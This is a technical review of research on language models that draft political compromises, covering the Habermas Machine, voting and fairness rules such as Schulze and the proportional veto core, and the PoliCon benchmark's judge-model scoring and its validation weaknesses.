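PoliCon's prompt sets many rules about form but gives the model no way to check whether its draft favours one side. Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, using 2,400 pairs of views about places such as parks, churches and neighbourhoods. In each pair, one person felt safe or welcome, the other felt unsafe or excluded, and both suggested improvements. The two people usually wrote about different places of the same type, so they were not in an actual dispute.

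The researchers had Claude 3 Opus write compromises with four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a single request for short, specific suggestions to which both views would be "equally empathetic". The second had Claude list each person's suggestions in turn, find what they had in common and then write compromises from that. The third added a step in which Claude scored its own compromises for closeness to each view and then tried to improve them. In the fourth, the scores came from a separate model trained on 3,000 pairs of texts to estimate how emotionally similar two people's experiences are. The program then sent each compromise back to Claude with its two scores and a request for a better one.

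If *s*_A and *s*_B are a compromise's similarity to the two views, its imbalance is

|*s*_A − *s*_B|,

and a value of zero is what Bhattacharyya and colleagues call empathic neutrality. They generated sixteen compromises for each pair of views, four with each prompt, and kept the four with the smallest imbalance. The prompt with outside feedback supplied 46% of those kept for the welcome topic and 50% for safety, while the simplest prompt supplied less than 1% of either. This comparison favours the feedback method, because the model that selected the compromises had also coached it.

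The test with people is better evidence. Fifty participants each read five pairs of views, took one person's side in each pair and rated five proposals from 1 to 100. Two proposals came from the feedback method, one from the simplest prompt and one from the step-by-step prompt, and the fifth was the other person's own suggestion. The two feedback proposals came first 37% and 40% of the time, compared with 18% for the step-by-step prompt, 5% for the simplest prompt and 0% for the other person's suggestion. The feedback method's advantage over the simplest prompt was statistically significant, but the step-by-step prompt's was not. The test did not include the third method, in which Claude scored its own work. Those scores had gone up, but the researchers saw almost no improvement in the compromises.

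An example about a park helps explain the difference. One person liked the park's openness and sense of community, and had mixed feelings about its lack of fences. The other wanted stricter leash laws and fines. The simplest prompt produced four suggestions, all about dogs. The suggestions from the step-by-step prompt included fences and visitor checks. One of the feedback versions proposed starting with education and putting fences only in busy areas, to keep the park open.

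The feedback suggestions in this example are also several times longer, and raters may have liked the extra detail as much as the balance. In a second example, about a church and a gay or transgender neighbour who felt unwelcome there, the feedback method produced a proposal for "regular open dialogue sessions" in a moderated, respectful setting, and the step-by-step prompt produced one in almost the same words. Bhattacharyya and colleagues annotate the feedback version as working well because both sides can share their experiences, and the step-by-step version as unlikely to progress without clear goals. Neither version settles whether the church should change anything, which is what the two people disagreed about.

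The measure can rate a bland text as more neutral than one that both people would probably prefer. A text with similarities of 0.2 and 0.2 counts as perfectly neutral, while one with 0.8 and 0.7 counts as slightly biased. The feedback prompt partly makes up for this by showing both scores and asking for higher ones, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues want future versions to take more account of how close the text is to each side. Similarity to a person's story doesn't establish that person's consent, and the raters were only imagining what someone else would accept.

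The feedback loop needs a large model and a scoring model every time it runs. To avoid this, the researchers trained two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on the feedback method's compromises. After ordinary fine-tuning, they continued the training with the loss

−log σ(*s*_good) − log σ(−*s*_own), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *s*_good is the log-probability that the model assigns to an approved compromise, and *s*_own is the log-probability of the fine-tuned model's own attempt. Reducing the loss makes the approved text more likely and the model's own attempt less likely. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the approved compromises, rose from 0.186 to 0.216 for Llama and from 0.185 to 0.234 for Mistral. In a separate test, a small model trained with a related loss wrote more balanced compromises than the original Mistral. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't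 have people rate the small models' texts, so it isn't clear whether people would find them more acceptable.

This kind of feedback would need some changes to work for a parliament. With four parties there are four similarity scores, and the program could prompt the model to raise the lowest, which would suit the Rawlsian goal. For a two-thirds majority, the text needs more support from some parties than from others, so it shouldn't aim to be equally close to all of them.

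## Choosing among several drafts

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt usually produces a different text each time. One draft about speed limits might mention lower limits near schools, and the next might leave them out. PoliCon scores whichever draft comes first. Other systems generate several drafts, estimate how much each party would like each one, and keep the best.

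If the parties' real opinions of the drafts follow a bell curve, the best of 16 drafts would be about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average one, and the best of 32 about 2.1, so doubling the number adds little. The program also has to estimate which draft is best. If its estimates have a correlation of only 0.5 with the parties' real opinions, its pick from 16 drafts will be about 0.9 standard deviations above average. Beyond about a dozen drafts, improving the estimates helps more than adding drafts.

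Choosing among drafts also separates writing them from deciding whose support counts. Bakker and colleagues could change the rule for combining the parties' scores without retraining the model that wrote the drafts.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The Habermas Machine consists of two language models and a rule for counting votes. Participants, usually five to a group, have five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The process then runs like this:

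1. A *generative model* reads the question and all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements. In their 2026 description, Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example, but in the experiments the model wrote 16.
2. A *personal reward model* uses each participant's opinion to score every candidate, and the program turns each person's scores into a predicted ranking.
3. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Tessler and colleagues call this a simulated election.
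4. The program repeats these steps until it has four winners. The participants rank them, and the Schulze method picks one, this time from real rankings.
5. Each participant privately writes a critique of that statement. The generative model uses the critiques, the opinions and the statement to write new candidates, and the program holds new simulated elections. The participants then rank the revised statements.
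6. Finally, the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. Critiques and revisions could continue for as long as the group wanted, but the experiments stopped after one round.

The machine generates 16 candidates for each of the four winning drafts, so participants read only four of 64 drafts. It uses the reward model's predictions to eliminate the other 60 before anyone in the group sees them. Apart from rejecting exact repeats, the machine does nothing to make the candidates differ. If all 16 lean towards the majority's view, the winner will too, whatever the counting rule.

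### How the two models learned, and which part mattered

Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model. The generative model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the reward model has 1.4 billion. The training data came from 2,473 people who discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups.

According to *habermas machine*, an online explainer of the paper and its supplement, the researchers fine-tuned the generative model on its own best statements in three rounds. In each round, new participants rated statements that the current model had written, and those with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7 became training data. Bakker and colleagues give the same cut-off for their own training examples in their appendix, but their main text gives 6. They chose not to filter by agreement because they wanted the model to keep producing statements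 with different stances for the selection step to choose from.

The reward model learned from participants' rankings, which the researchers broke up into pairs. If *r*(*s*) is the score that the model gives statement *s* for a particular person, the predicted probability that this person prefers *s* to *t* is

*e*^*r*(*s*) / (*e*^*r*(*s*) + *e*^*r*(*t*)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into choice probabilities. If two statements score 2 and 1, the person should prefer the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable.

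The supplement also compares this small model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the researchers prompted to predict the same rankings. Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the small model. It dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models could do without special training.

Tessler and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the machine to measure how much each mattered. The explainer describes one session, on whether voting should be compulsory, with statements from four versions of the machine: the complete one, one without the simulated election, one without fine-tuning, and one with neither. The complete version won the first vote with a statement that the government should encourage turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. After the critiques, the version without the simulated election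 won.

The full comparison tested four versions of the system with 1,692 participants in 349 groups. Looking back on it in 2026, Tessler and colleagues write that the simulated election, meaning the reward model and the counting rule together, did the most to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. Each version had both components or neither, so the comparison can't show whether the Schulze method worked better than another counting rule would have.

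In 2022, fine-tuning had seemed more important than selection. Bakker and colleagues measured the effect of selection by comparing their complete system with a fine-tuned model that wrote a single draft, and the effect of fine-tuning by comparing that model with one only prompted with examples. In their regression of agreement ratings, selection had a coefficient of 0.12 and fine-tuning one of 0.40. On unfamiliar topics, the coefficients were closer, at 0.26 and 0.35. Selection may have mattered more in the later project because the reward model was better, but so much else had changed that it's hard to tell.

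### The older rule: adding up predicted agreement

Bakker and colleagues also generated 16 candidates and had a reward model predict each person's agreement, but they combined the predictions without an election. If *u*ᵢ is the predicted agreement of person *i*, the value of a draft to a group of *n* people is

*W*_α = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. At α = 0 the formula becomes the average, which gives utilitarian selection. As α grows, the lowest score counts for more and more, until only that score matters, which gives Rawlsian selection.

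At α = 1, the general formula would divide by zero, so *W* is instead the *n*th root of the product of all the scores, which economists call Nash welfare. For any α the researchers choose, the program computes *W* for all 16 drafts and keeps the draft with the highest value.

Participants preferred the utilitarian version's statements to those of prompted models in more than 70% of comparisons. They also rated its best statement above the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. In 40.8% of cases where a question had divided a group, it produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

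However, changing the rule made no reliable difference. Participants rated statements chosen with α at zero (utilitarian), one and infinity (Rawlsian). Contrary to expectation, the utilitarian choices did not have the highest average rating, and the Rawlsian choices did not have the highest minimum. Only one comparison was clearly different from chance, and in it the utilitarian choices had a higher minimum rating than the Rawlsian ones. Bakker and colleagues think this may be because utilitarian selection was already raising the ratings of the least satisfied members. Prediction errors may also have contributed. A Rawlsian choice depends on one person's predicted score, so a single bad prediction can decide it, whereas errors partly cancel out in an average.

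Adding up scores is also valid only if one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it lets people gain influence by exaggerating. For these reasons, Tessler and colleagues switched to rankings.

### How the Schulze method counts

The Schulze method starts by comparing drafts in pairs. If one draft beats each of the others, it wins. Sometimes there is no such draft. Suppose nine people rank drafts X, Y and Z:

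- four people prefer X to Y to Z
- three people prefer Z to X to Y
- two people prefer Y to Z to X

Draft X beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4, so no draft beats both of the others.

To break the cycle, the method compares chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest link. X beats Y with 7 votes and Y beats Z with 6, so the chain from X to Z has strength 6. Z beats X directly with only 5, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, because its direct victory has strength 7 and the chain from Y through Z to X has only 5. X therefore wins. In general, if *p*(X, Y) is the strength of the strongest chain from X to Y, X ranks above Y when *p*(X, Y) > *p*(Y, X).

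Several drafts from one model may express the same idea, so Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule under which similar drafts don't split the vote. Suppose six of nine people like an idea that appears in three drafts. If everyone votes only for their favourite, those drafts might get two votes each and lose to a draft of a different idea that gets three. Under the Schulze method, extra copies of a draft can't split the vote this way.

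*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* criticises this choice. The protection strictly covers only copies that everyone ranks together, with no other draft in between, and drafts by a language model are rarely that alike. The method can also override a minority's strong objection to satisfy a slim majority's mild preference. For example, if a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insult wins as long as a slight majority prefers it, however many neutral statements there are.

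### One set of scores, three winners

Three parties score three drafts, with higher numbers meaning more support:

| Draft | Party one | Party two | Party three | Total | Minimum | Against the other drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 1 | Beats B and C, 2 to 1 each |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | Loses to A and C |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | Beats B, loses to A |

Under the utilitarian rule C wins, under the Rawlsian rule B wins, and under the Schulze method A wins.

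Choosing A gives party three the draft it likes least. The Schulze method uses only the order of each party's preferences, so the result would be the same if party three had given A a score of 3.9. The other two parties outvote party three even though each prefers A to C by only one point. In the Habermas Machine, party three could still object in its critique, but the group would start from a text that party three almost completely rejects.

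Choosing C over A lowers the scores of parties one and two by a point each and raises party three's by three points, so the total rises. Choosing B over C lowers the first two scores by another point each and raises party three's by only one, so the total falls. The utilitarian rule therefore selects C. A rule between the utilitarian and Rawlsian extremes would usually select C too. With the formula from Bakker and colleagues, C ranks above B until α reaches about 3.4.

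The best choice depends on what the text is for. If every party has to sign, and none will sign a draft it scores below 5, only B can become an agreement, even though it loses both of its pairwise comparisons. If two of the three parties can pass a resolution, A will pass most easily, but party three will have little reason to feel that the text represents its position.

### Applying a fairness rule to every word

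All of these rules leave the generative model in control of which drafts exist. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that this gives the model power over the agenda, much like an official who decides which motions a parliament can vote on. They propose bringing the parties' preferences into the writing itself. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of decisions made one after another.)

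A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a base model proposes a few likely next tokens. Blair and Larson also create a version of the model for each party by prompting it with that party's opinion. If party *i*'s version gives token *a*ₜ the probability πᵢ(*a*ₜ) after the text so far, the party's score for a complete text X is

*U*ᵢ(X) = log πᵢ(*a*₁) + log πᵢ(*a*₂) + … + log πᵢ(*a*ₗ).

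A text scores well with a party if it is the kind of text a model given that party's opinion would write. The program then looks for the text whose lowest score from any party is highest, as in Rawlsian selection.

There are too many possible texts to try them all, so Blair and Larson use two shortcuts. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of promising partial texts, four in their tests, and extends each one at every step. *Finite lookahead* tries out the next few tokens before committing to one. Without lookahead, the program might keep choosing vague words because every definite one upsets somebody. For example, an airline would object to "Night flights should stop" but might accept "Night flights should stop once the new runway opens".

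Neither shortcut comes with a proof of fairness. Blair and Larson do have one for a different product, a lottery that assigns each possible text a probability. They choose the lottery that maximises the product of the parties' expected scores, with the text's probability under each party's model as the score. This lottery lies in the *core*, which means that no group of parties could do better with its fair share of the probability. Formally, no group S among *n* parties can find another lottery *q* for which

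(|S| / *n*) × *U*ᵢ(*q*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*)

holds for every member of the group, with a strict gain for at least one, where *p* is the chosen lottery.

With the scores in the table, party three would get 1 if the program chose A for certain. Its fair share is a third of the probability, and it could expect 5/3, or about 1.7, by putting all of that on B. This gives it grounds to reject A, the Schulze winner. It has no such grounds against C, which gives it 4. Parties one and two can't do better than C either, because putting their combined share on A would give them two thirds of 7, or about 4.7, and C gives them 6. For these scores, the lottery that maximises the product puts all its probability on C.

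Real lotteries would usually spread the probability over several texts, and a party could still be unlucky in the draw. The calculation is also enormous, since a text of 50 tokens with two options per token has about a quadrillion versions. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at once, but then the guarantee covers only the texts that remain, and they prove there is no limit to how much worse these can be. Their test of the lottery used artificial texts four tokens long.

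They tested the search for a single text on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each text by its *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the text is under a party's version of the model, and used the highest value among the parties, so lower scores are better. Beam search averaged 2.87, lookahead 4.18, and the best of four ordinary drafts 6.35. A prompt-based version of the Habermas Machine averaged 9.67, and statements from the original machine averaged 15.69.

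This comparison strongly favours the new methods, because the search optimises almost exactly what the test measures. The original statements also came from Chinchilla, and Llama is likely to assign lower probabilities to another model's style, whatever the content. Nobody asked the participants which text they preferred. In a separate check with 42 people's opinions on abortion, these probabilities did predict how people rated statements, and predicted better when the model was given more of each opinion. But Blair and Larson describe the correlation as "still somewhat low". A bland sentence could do well on this measure because any of the parties might have written it.

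### Looking for a text halfway between two others

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, assume that each party has an ideal text and supports other texts less the further they are from it. They measure distance using an *embedding*, which turns each text into a list of 512 numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. They also include a status quo, the text that applies if nobody agrees on anything.

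At first each party forms a coalition of its own. The mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise at the point *x* that minimises

(*n*₁ × distance(*x*, *p*₁) + *n*₂ × distance(*x*, *p*₂)) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the coalitions' current texts and *n*₁ and *n*₂ their sizes, so a larger coalition pulls the compromise towards itself. In the simplest version, members accept if the proposal is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. Those who accept form a new coalition, and the process repeats until one coalition has a majority.

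A point in this space may not match any sentence. Briman and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 write ten sentences that combined the two coalitions' texts, and picked the one whose embedding was closest to the weighted average of the two texts' embeddings. They simulated between 10 and 1,000 parties, each with an ideal sentence of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming.

With ten candidates per proposal, the process took an average of 4.8 rounds to reach a majority. With the same prompt but only one candidate, it took 7.5, so having several drafts helped here too. Even completely random sentences reached a majority, after an average of 41.8 rounds. This suggests that these parties were easy to please, since a proposal only had to improve on the status quo.

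The process has been proven to end only under narrow conditions. Edith Elkind and colleagues showed in an earlier model that it ends if parties move only to larger coalitions with texts they strictly prefer to the status quo. The result also holds for Briman and colleagues' process when each coalition must approve a move unanimously. For looser rules, they rely on simulations. Most settings produced a majority in every run, but some runs were still going after 10,000 rounds when the parties followed the simple acceptance rule and a coalition could move only with enough of its members' approval.

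Even when the process works, it can leave a party out. In the paper's toy example, the mediator offers parties B and C a text halfway between their ideals. Both accept, and because two out of three is a majority, the process stops before the mediator has asked party A. The process also assumes that the distance between embeddings reflects preference, which is doubtful. "We should ban night flights" and "We should allow night flights" share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding may well place them close together. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in every field.

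### Giving minorities a veto over a large pool

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* keeps the idea of selecting from finished drafts but changes what the winner has to satisfy. Its standard is the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with 30% of the voters can block a draft if all its members prefer the same set of other drafts, and that set makes up more than 70% of the pool. Larger groups need to agree on less. For a group T among *n* voters and a set of preferred drafts S, the condition is

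share of the pool in S > 1 − |T| / *n* + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Any draft that no group can block is in the core. The smallest ε at which a draft gets in, its *critical ε*, measures how far it falls short, and zero is the best possible value.

In the example with three drafts, party three makes up a third of the voters, so it can block A only if it prefers more than two thirds of the pool to A. It prefers B and C, which are exactly two thirds, so it narrowly fails. If the model wrote a fourth draft that party three also preferred to A, the share would rise to three quarters and the veto would succeed. A party's protection therefore depends on how many acceptable alternatives the pool contains, so the model that writes the drafts still has some control over the result.

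The program samples many drafts. It then picks a voter at random, deletes that voter's least favourite draft, and repeats these two steps until one draft remains. The same voter can be picked more than once. With only three drafts there are two deletions, and A wins whenever party three isn't picked for either, which happens four times in nine. With a large pool, every sizeable group gets many deletions, so luck matters much less.

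For a tolerance (ε) of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the proof shows that about 30 drafts are enough to include one that no group can block, but the procedure needs about 10,800 to identify such a draft. The size of this larger pool grows with 1/ε², which the paper proves no method can avoid in the worst case, but doesn't depend on the number of voters.

In practice, much smaller pools did well. The tests used 100 simulated voters per run, each with a statement that GPT-5 mini had written from a fictional person's profile. The selection rules had access to only 20 voters and 20 statements, but the scores took account of all 100. The tests used a related rule, Veto by Consumption, and compared it with the Schulze method and with GPT models that wrote a new statement directly from a prompt. This table gives the average critical ε as a percentage:

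| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by Consumption | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GPT, topic only | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| GPT, 20 statements | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| GPT, statements and rankings | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
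| GPT, voters' profiles | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Random statement from outside the pool | 7.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.10 |

Veto by Consumption came first on every topic, as expected of a rule designed for this measure. According to the paper's text, the prompted models did better than the Schulze method, but Schulze beat all of them on four of the six topics. On four topics, prompting a model with only the 20 statements, which is closest to what PoliCon does, gave worse results than a random statement. Most of these gaps are tiny, though. With 100 voters, one percentage point is one person.

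The differences became much larger when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, the prompted models' critical ε rose to between 10.7% and 27.8%, compared with 13.6% for a random statement and 0.13% for Veto by Consumption. According to the paper, developers train these models to suit the general population, so the common ground they write may not suit a group with unusual views. The models did best when they had the voters' profiles, but even then their statements fell short of the core by about a tenth of the voters.

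## Scoring drafts by simulated party votes

The real party groups can't vote on PoliCon's drafts, so a judge model simulates their votes. All of PoliCon's findings about which models draft well, and which parties those models favour, therefore depend on the judge model.

### The judge's two questions

The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each party it receives the background, the draft, and the party's name and position. It then answers two questions on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 9 ("perfectly"), with a one-sentence explanation each time. One question is how far the draft provides specific implementation details that capture the party's position. The other is how feasible the draft is. If *m*ᵢ is the score for match and *f*ᵢ the score for feasibility, the party's support is

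*u*ᵢ = (*m*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ) / 2.

Zhang and colleagues treat the average score as the share of the party's members who would vote in favour, so a 7 means about 70%, although neither question mentions voting. They justify this by arguing that the scores resemble real votes when the judge reads real resolutions.

Because the two scores are averaged, a draft's feasibility can make up for a party's dislike of it. If a draft is very practical but does almost nothing that a party wants, with *f* = 9 and *m* = 1, the party's support is 5, as though half its members would vote for it. If every party had those scores, the draft would get exactly half the votes, just short of a simple majority. Real parties often reject practical proposals because they dislike them. However, the two scores probably move together to some extent, because under the feasibility guidelines a draft also gets credit for dealing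 with a party's concerns, even though the judge is told in the question to ignore whether the draft matches the party's position.

Under the scoring guidelines, a draft gets a match score of 7 to 9 if it addresses every point in a party's position with concrete measures. It gets 4 to 6 if it covers at least half of the points or follows a slightly different timetable. It gets 0 to 3 if it omits key points, promotes what the party opposes, or only rephrases the position without adding implementation details.

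That last rule works against faithfulness. Suppose a party wants better mental health care for farmers and doesn't say how to provide it. Under the guidelines, a draft that only repeats this demand should get at most 3. A draft that proposes a €40 million programme with an office in every member state by 2028 could score far higher, although the party never mentioned money, offices or a date and might object to all of them. The guidelines penalise details that are impractical or that conflict with the position, but they have no penalty for adding details that no party proposed. *Judging a Review by its Cover* warns of a related risk, that a judge model scoring peer reviews may give a high score because the text is fluent, organised and polished.

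A score also can't show which party a clause came from. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates coalition talks with software agents, and auditing is one of its aims.

### The dairy vote in points

On the judge's scale, the 60% total for the dairy resolution becomes

0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.0,

with the Greens first, then the People's Party, the Left and the EFD. A two-thirds majority needs 6.67, so the resolution fails.

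The easiest way to pass the draft would have been to win over more of the Greens. Each extra point from them adds 0.5 to the total, compared with 0.2 for the Left and 0.1 for the EFD. The People's Party is already at the maximum. If the Greens stayed at 5, the Left would have to rise to 9 and the EFD to 6 for the draft to pass. An obvious first change was to add the Greens' demand for a 5% cut in milk quotas, which the draft omitted.

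The result also depends on where the scale ends. The benchmark converts real vote shares to tenths, rounded down and capped at 9, so a unanimous parliament scores only 9.0. But the pass marks are 5 and 6.67, as if the scale went up to 10. If 69% of every party voted yes, the total would be 6.0 and the text would fail the two-thirds mark, although 69% is more than two thirds. If a 9 meant full support, as the label "perfectly" suggests, the two-thirds mark would be 6.0 and the dairy resolution would be right at the pass mark.

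An earlier version of the paper includes an even closer result, on the EU's association agreement with Georgia. The draft, by Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 9 with the Greens, who had 40% of the seats, and 9 with the Socialists, who had 20%. It scored 3 with both the EFD and the Left, who had 20% each. The total was 6.6, 0.07 short of passing, so one more point from either the EFD or the Left would have been enough. The draft got its two 9s even though it names all four parties and states their seat shares, which the current drafting prompt forbids and no real resolution would do.

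The same model wrote a draft for only the Socialists and the Left, which scored 8 with the Left. Both drafts cover self-determination, internal governance, fair economic terms and toxic waste. The two-party draft covers them in more detail and proposes integrating Georgia's economy in phases. The four-party draft promises full support for Georgia's territorial integrity, which conflicts with the Left's concern for autonomy in the breakaway regions. It isn't clear how much of the five-point drop came from this conflict and how much from the missing detail.

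### How closely the scores follow real votes

To validate the judge, Zhang and colleagues had it score resolutions that the European Parliament had voted on. They drew 100 issues for every combination of party, topic and parliamentary term, about 41,800 cases. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual votes. More than 72% of the scores were within one standard deviation (1.90 points) of the vote, and the judge overestimated support slightly more often than it underestimated it.

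The test covers 2,225 issues and at most eight parties, which gives no more than 17,800 different party-issue pairs. Many pairs must therefore have appeared more than once, so the test is smaller than it looks. The sample is still large, and repetition alone wouldn't produce a high correlation.

The judge's errors are also less even than the standard deviation might suggest, since most scores are close to the real vote and some are far off. Zhang and colleagues define both scores and votes as whole numbers, so the 72% of scores within 1.90 points of the vote are at most one point off. For the standard deviation to reach 1.90, the other 28% must have a root-mean-square error above three points.

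A more serious problem is that the positions already contain information about the votes, because DeepSeek-R1 had to choose verbs that matched each party's vote. When the judge sees the real resolution next to a position that "fully endorses" it, it is likely to give a high score. So the correlation partly measures how well GPT-4o-mini can recover the vote figures from DeepSeek-R1's verbs. European party groups usually vote as blocs, so much of the variation is between groups where nearly everyone voted in favour and groups where almost no one did, and a verb such as "endorses" or "rejects" is enough to distinguish them.

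A simple control would be to show the judge the positions without any resolution. If its guesses still correlated at about 0.8 with the votes, reading the resolution would add very little.

The same problem affects new drafts. Zhang and colleagues replaced the word "resolution" with "issue" in the positions so that they would make sense alongside a text written later. A party that fully endorsed a particular resolution on fishing quotas may now appear to endorse the issue of fishing quotas, and the judge could easily predict that the party would vote for any reasonable draft on the subject. The test against real votes can't detect this because it uses only the original resolutions.

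### What the human ratings answer

Zhang and colleagues also collected 300 human ratings of 100 drafts, and the judge's scores differed from these by 1.61 points on average. No parliament ever voted on the drafts, so the judge could not have recovered a real vote on them from the positions. The ratings address part of the circularity objection because they suggest that the judge can compare a position with an unfamiliar text somewhat as a person would.

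Ratings of drafts against condensed positions can't show that the positions are accurate, because they miss whatever was lost in condensing. They also don't justify the guidelines' preference for detail. Only people who speak for a party could say whether it would welcome a €40 million programme it never asked for, because a rater can't tell this from a few sentences of text.

An average error is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings vary. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 9, a judge that always answered 4.5 would be off by 2.5 points on average, so GPT-4o-mini's average error of 1.61 would be a clear improvement. If the ratings formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, a judge that always gave the average rating would be off by 1.6 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini would be no better.

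Errors of this size can easily change a single result. Suppose the judge's errors for the four parties in the dairy example are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.90. The total then has a standard deviation of

1.90 × √(0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.1 points.

The resolution missed the threshold by 0.67, so it would have had a little more than a one in four chance of passing a real vote. If the errors tend in the same direction, for example because the judge scores detailed drafts too high, the total is even less reliable. Averaging over the hundreds of issues in the benchmark mostly cancels out random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias toward detail.

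### Similarity and other cheap checks

A judge model has to read the draft again for every party. *Cosine similarity* is cheaper because a program only has to compare the lists of numbers in the texts' embeddings. For a party's position A and a draft B, the similarity is

(A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖).

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. A result of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

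*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) used this measure to compare three models that proposed agreements to pairs of people. Thirty students at the Hellenic Open University held 75 sessions in Greek on questions such as whether patients with healthy lifestyles should get priority in healthcare. A model proposed a text and, if the students rejected it, tried again with their feedback. The average similarity between a student's first opinion and the text the pair accepted was 0.64. ChatGPT 4.0 had the highest average at 0.70, followed by AI21's Jamba at 0.61 and Mistral Large 2 at 0.58.

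ChatGPT also needed the fewest rounds, and Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles think that staying close to people's opinions helped it get agreement sooner. But in discussions that had not yet reached agreement, the first proposals from ChatGPT and Jamba had an average similarity of about 0.75, which is higher than the averages for the texts that people accepted. A text can therefore resemble both opinions and still be unacceptable. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles acknowledge that cosine similarity may miss qualitative aspects of agreement.

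One reason is that embeddings are better at capturing what a text is about than which side it takes. GPT-4o-mini can at least respond to the word "opposes". One advantage of similarity over PoliCon's judge is that it doesn't reward implementation details as such. Similarity is a poor substitute for a vote, but it might help identify a party whose concerns are missing from a draft altogether.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a classifier built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to check only whether a consensus statement leans the same way as the majority. Even when nobody was trying to manipulate the models, the share of statements that did not match the majority view was 56% for both the Habermas Machine and GPT-4.1 Nano, 60% for Apertus 8B and 63% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these mismatches may be good compromises, since a consensus text isn't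 supposed to repeat whatever most people think. The classifier can detect a statement that leans against the majority, but it doesn't measure whether the statement gives a minority anything it wanted.

### How often the models succeeded

Zhang and colleagues combined the issues with five goals and two, four or six parties to make 28,620 scenarios. For each issue, they chose the parties whose votes had differed most. They tested six models, and the table gives the results for two, four and six parties in that order. The first three columns of results show the percentage of drafts that passed. The Rawlsian column shows the least satisfied party's average score, and the utilitarian column shows the average score of all parties, both out of 9.

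| Model | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Veto | Utilitarian | Rawlsian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 / 90 / 90 | 53 / 57 / 58 | 61 / 66 / 70 | 6.39 / 6.56 / 6.68 | 4.60 / 3.91 / 3.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87 / 89 / 93 | 52 / 57 / 63 | 58 / 64 / 71 | 6.38 / 6.62 / 6.77 | 4.52 / 3.78 / 3.42 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 87 / 92 | 51 / 57 / 63 | 54 / 62 / 69 | 6.40 / 6.62 / 6.80 | 4.50 / 3.80 / 3.42 |
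| Qwen2.5-72B | 76 / 82 / 88 | 40 / 47 / 49 | 50 / 57 / 65 | 6.11 / 6.39 / 6.53 | 4.11 / 3.46 / 3.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 / 78 / 86 | 37 / 45 / 48 | 46 / 55 / 63 | 6.08 / 6.40 / 6.56 | 3.98 / 3.42 / 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74 / 80 / 87 | 34 / 39 / 40 | 47 / 55 / 62 | 6.01 / 6.27 / 6.38 | 4.02 / 3.50 / 3.19 |

Drafts from the best two models passed 87 to 93% of simple-majority votes. The two baselines were Random, which uses random resolutions, and Greedy, which uses one party's position in place of a draft. Greedy passed 73 to 80% of simple-majority votes. With two parties, Llama's drafts, written to reconcile both positions, passed 72%, slightly less than Greedy's worst result. The better models improve on Greedy, but most of their success can be achieved without any compromise.

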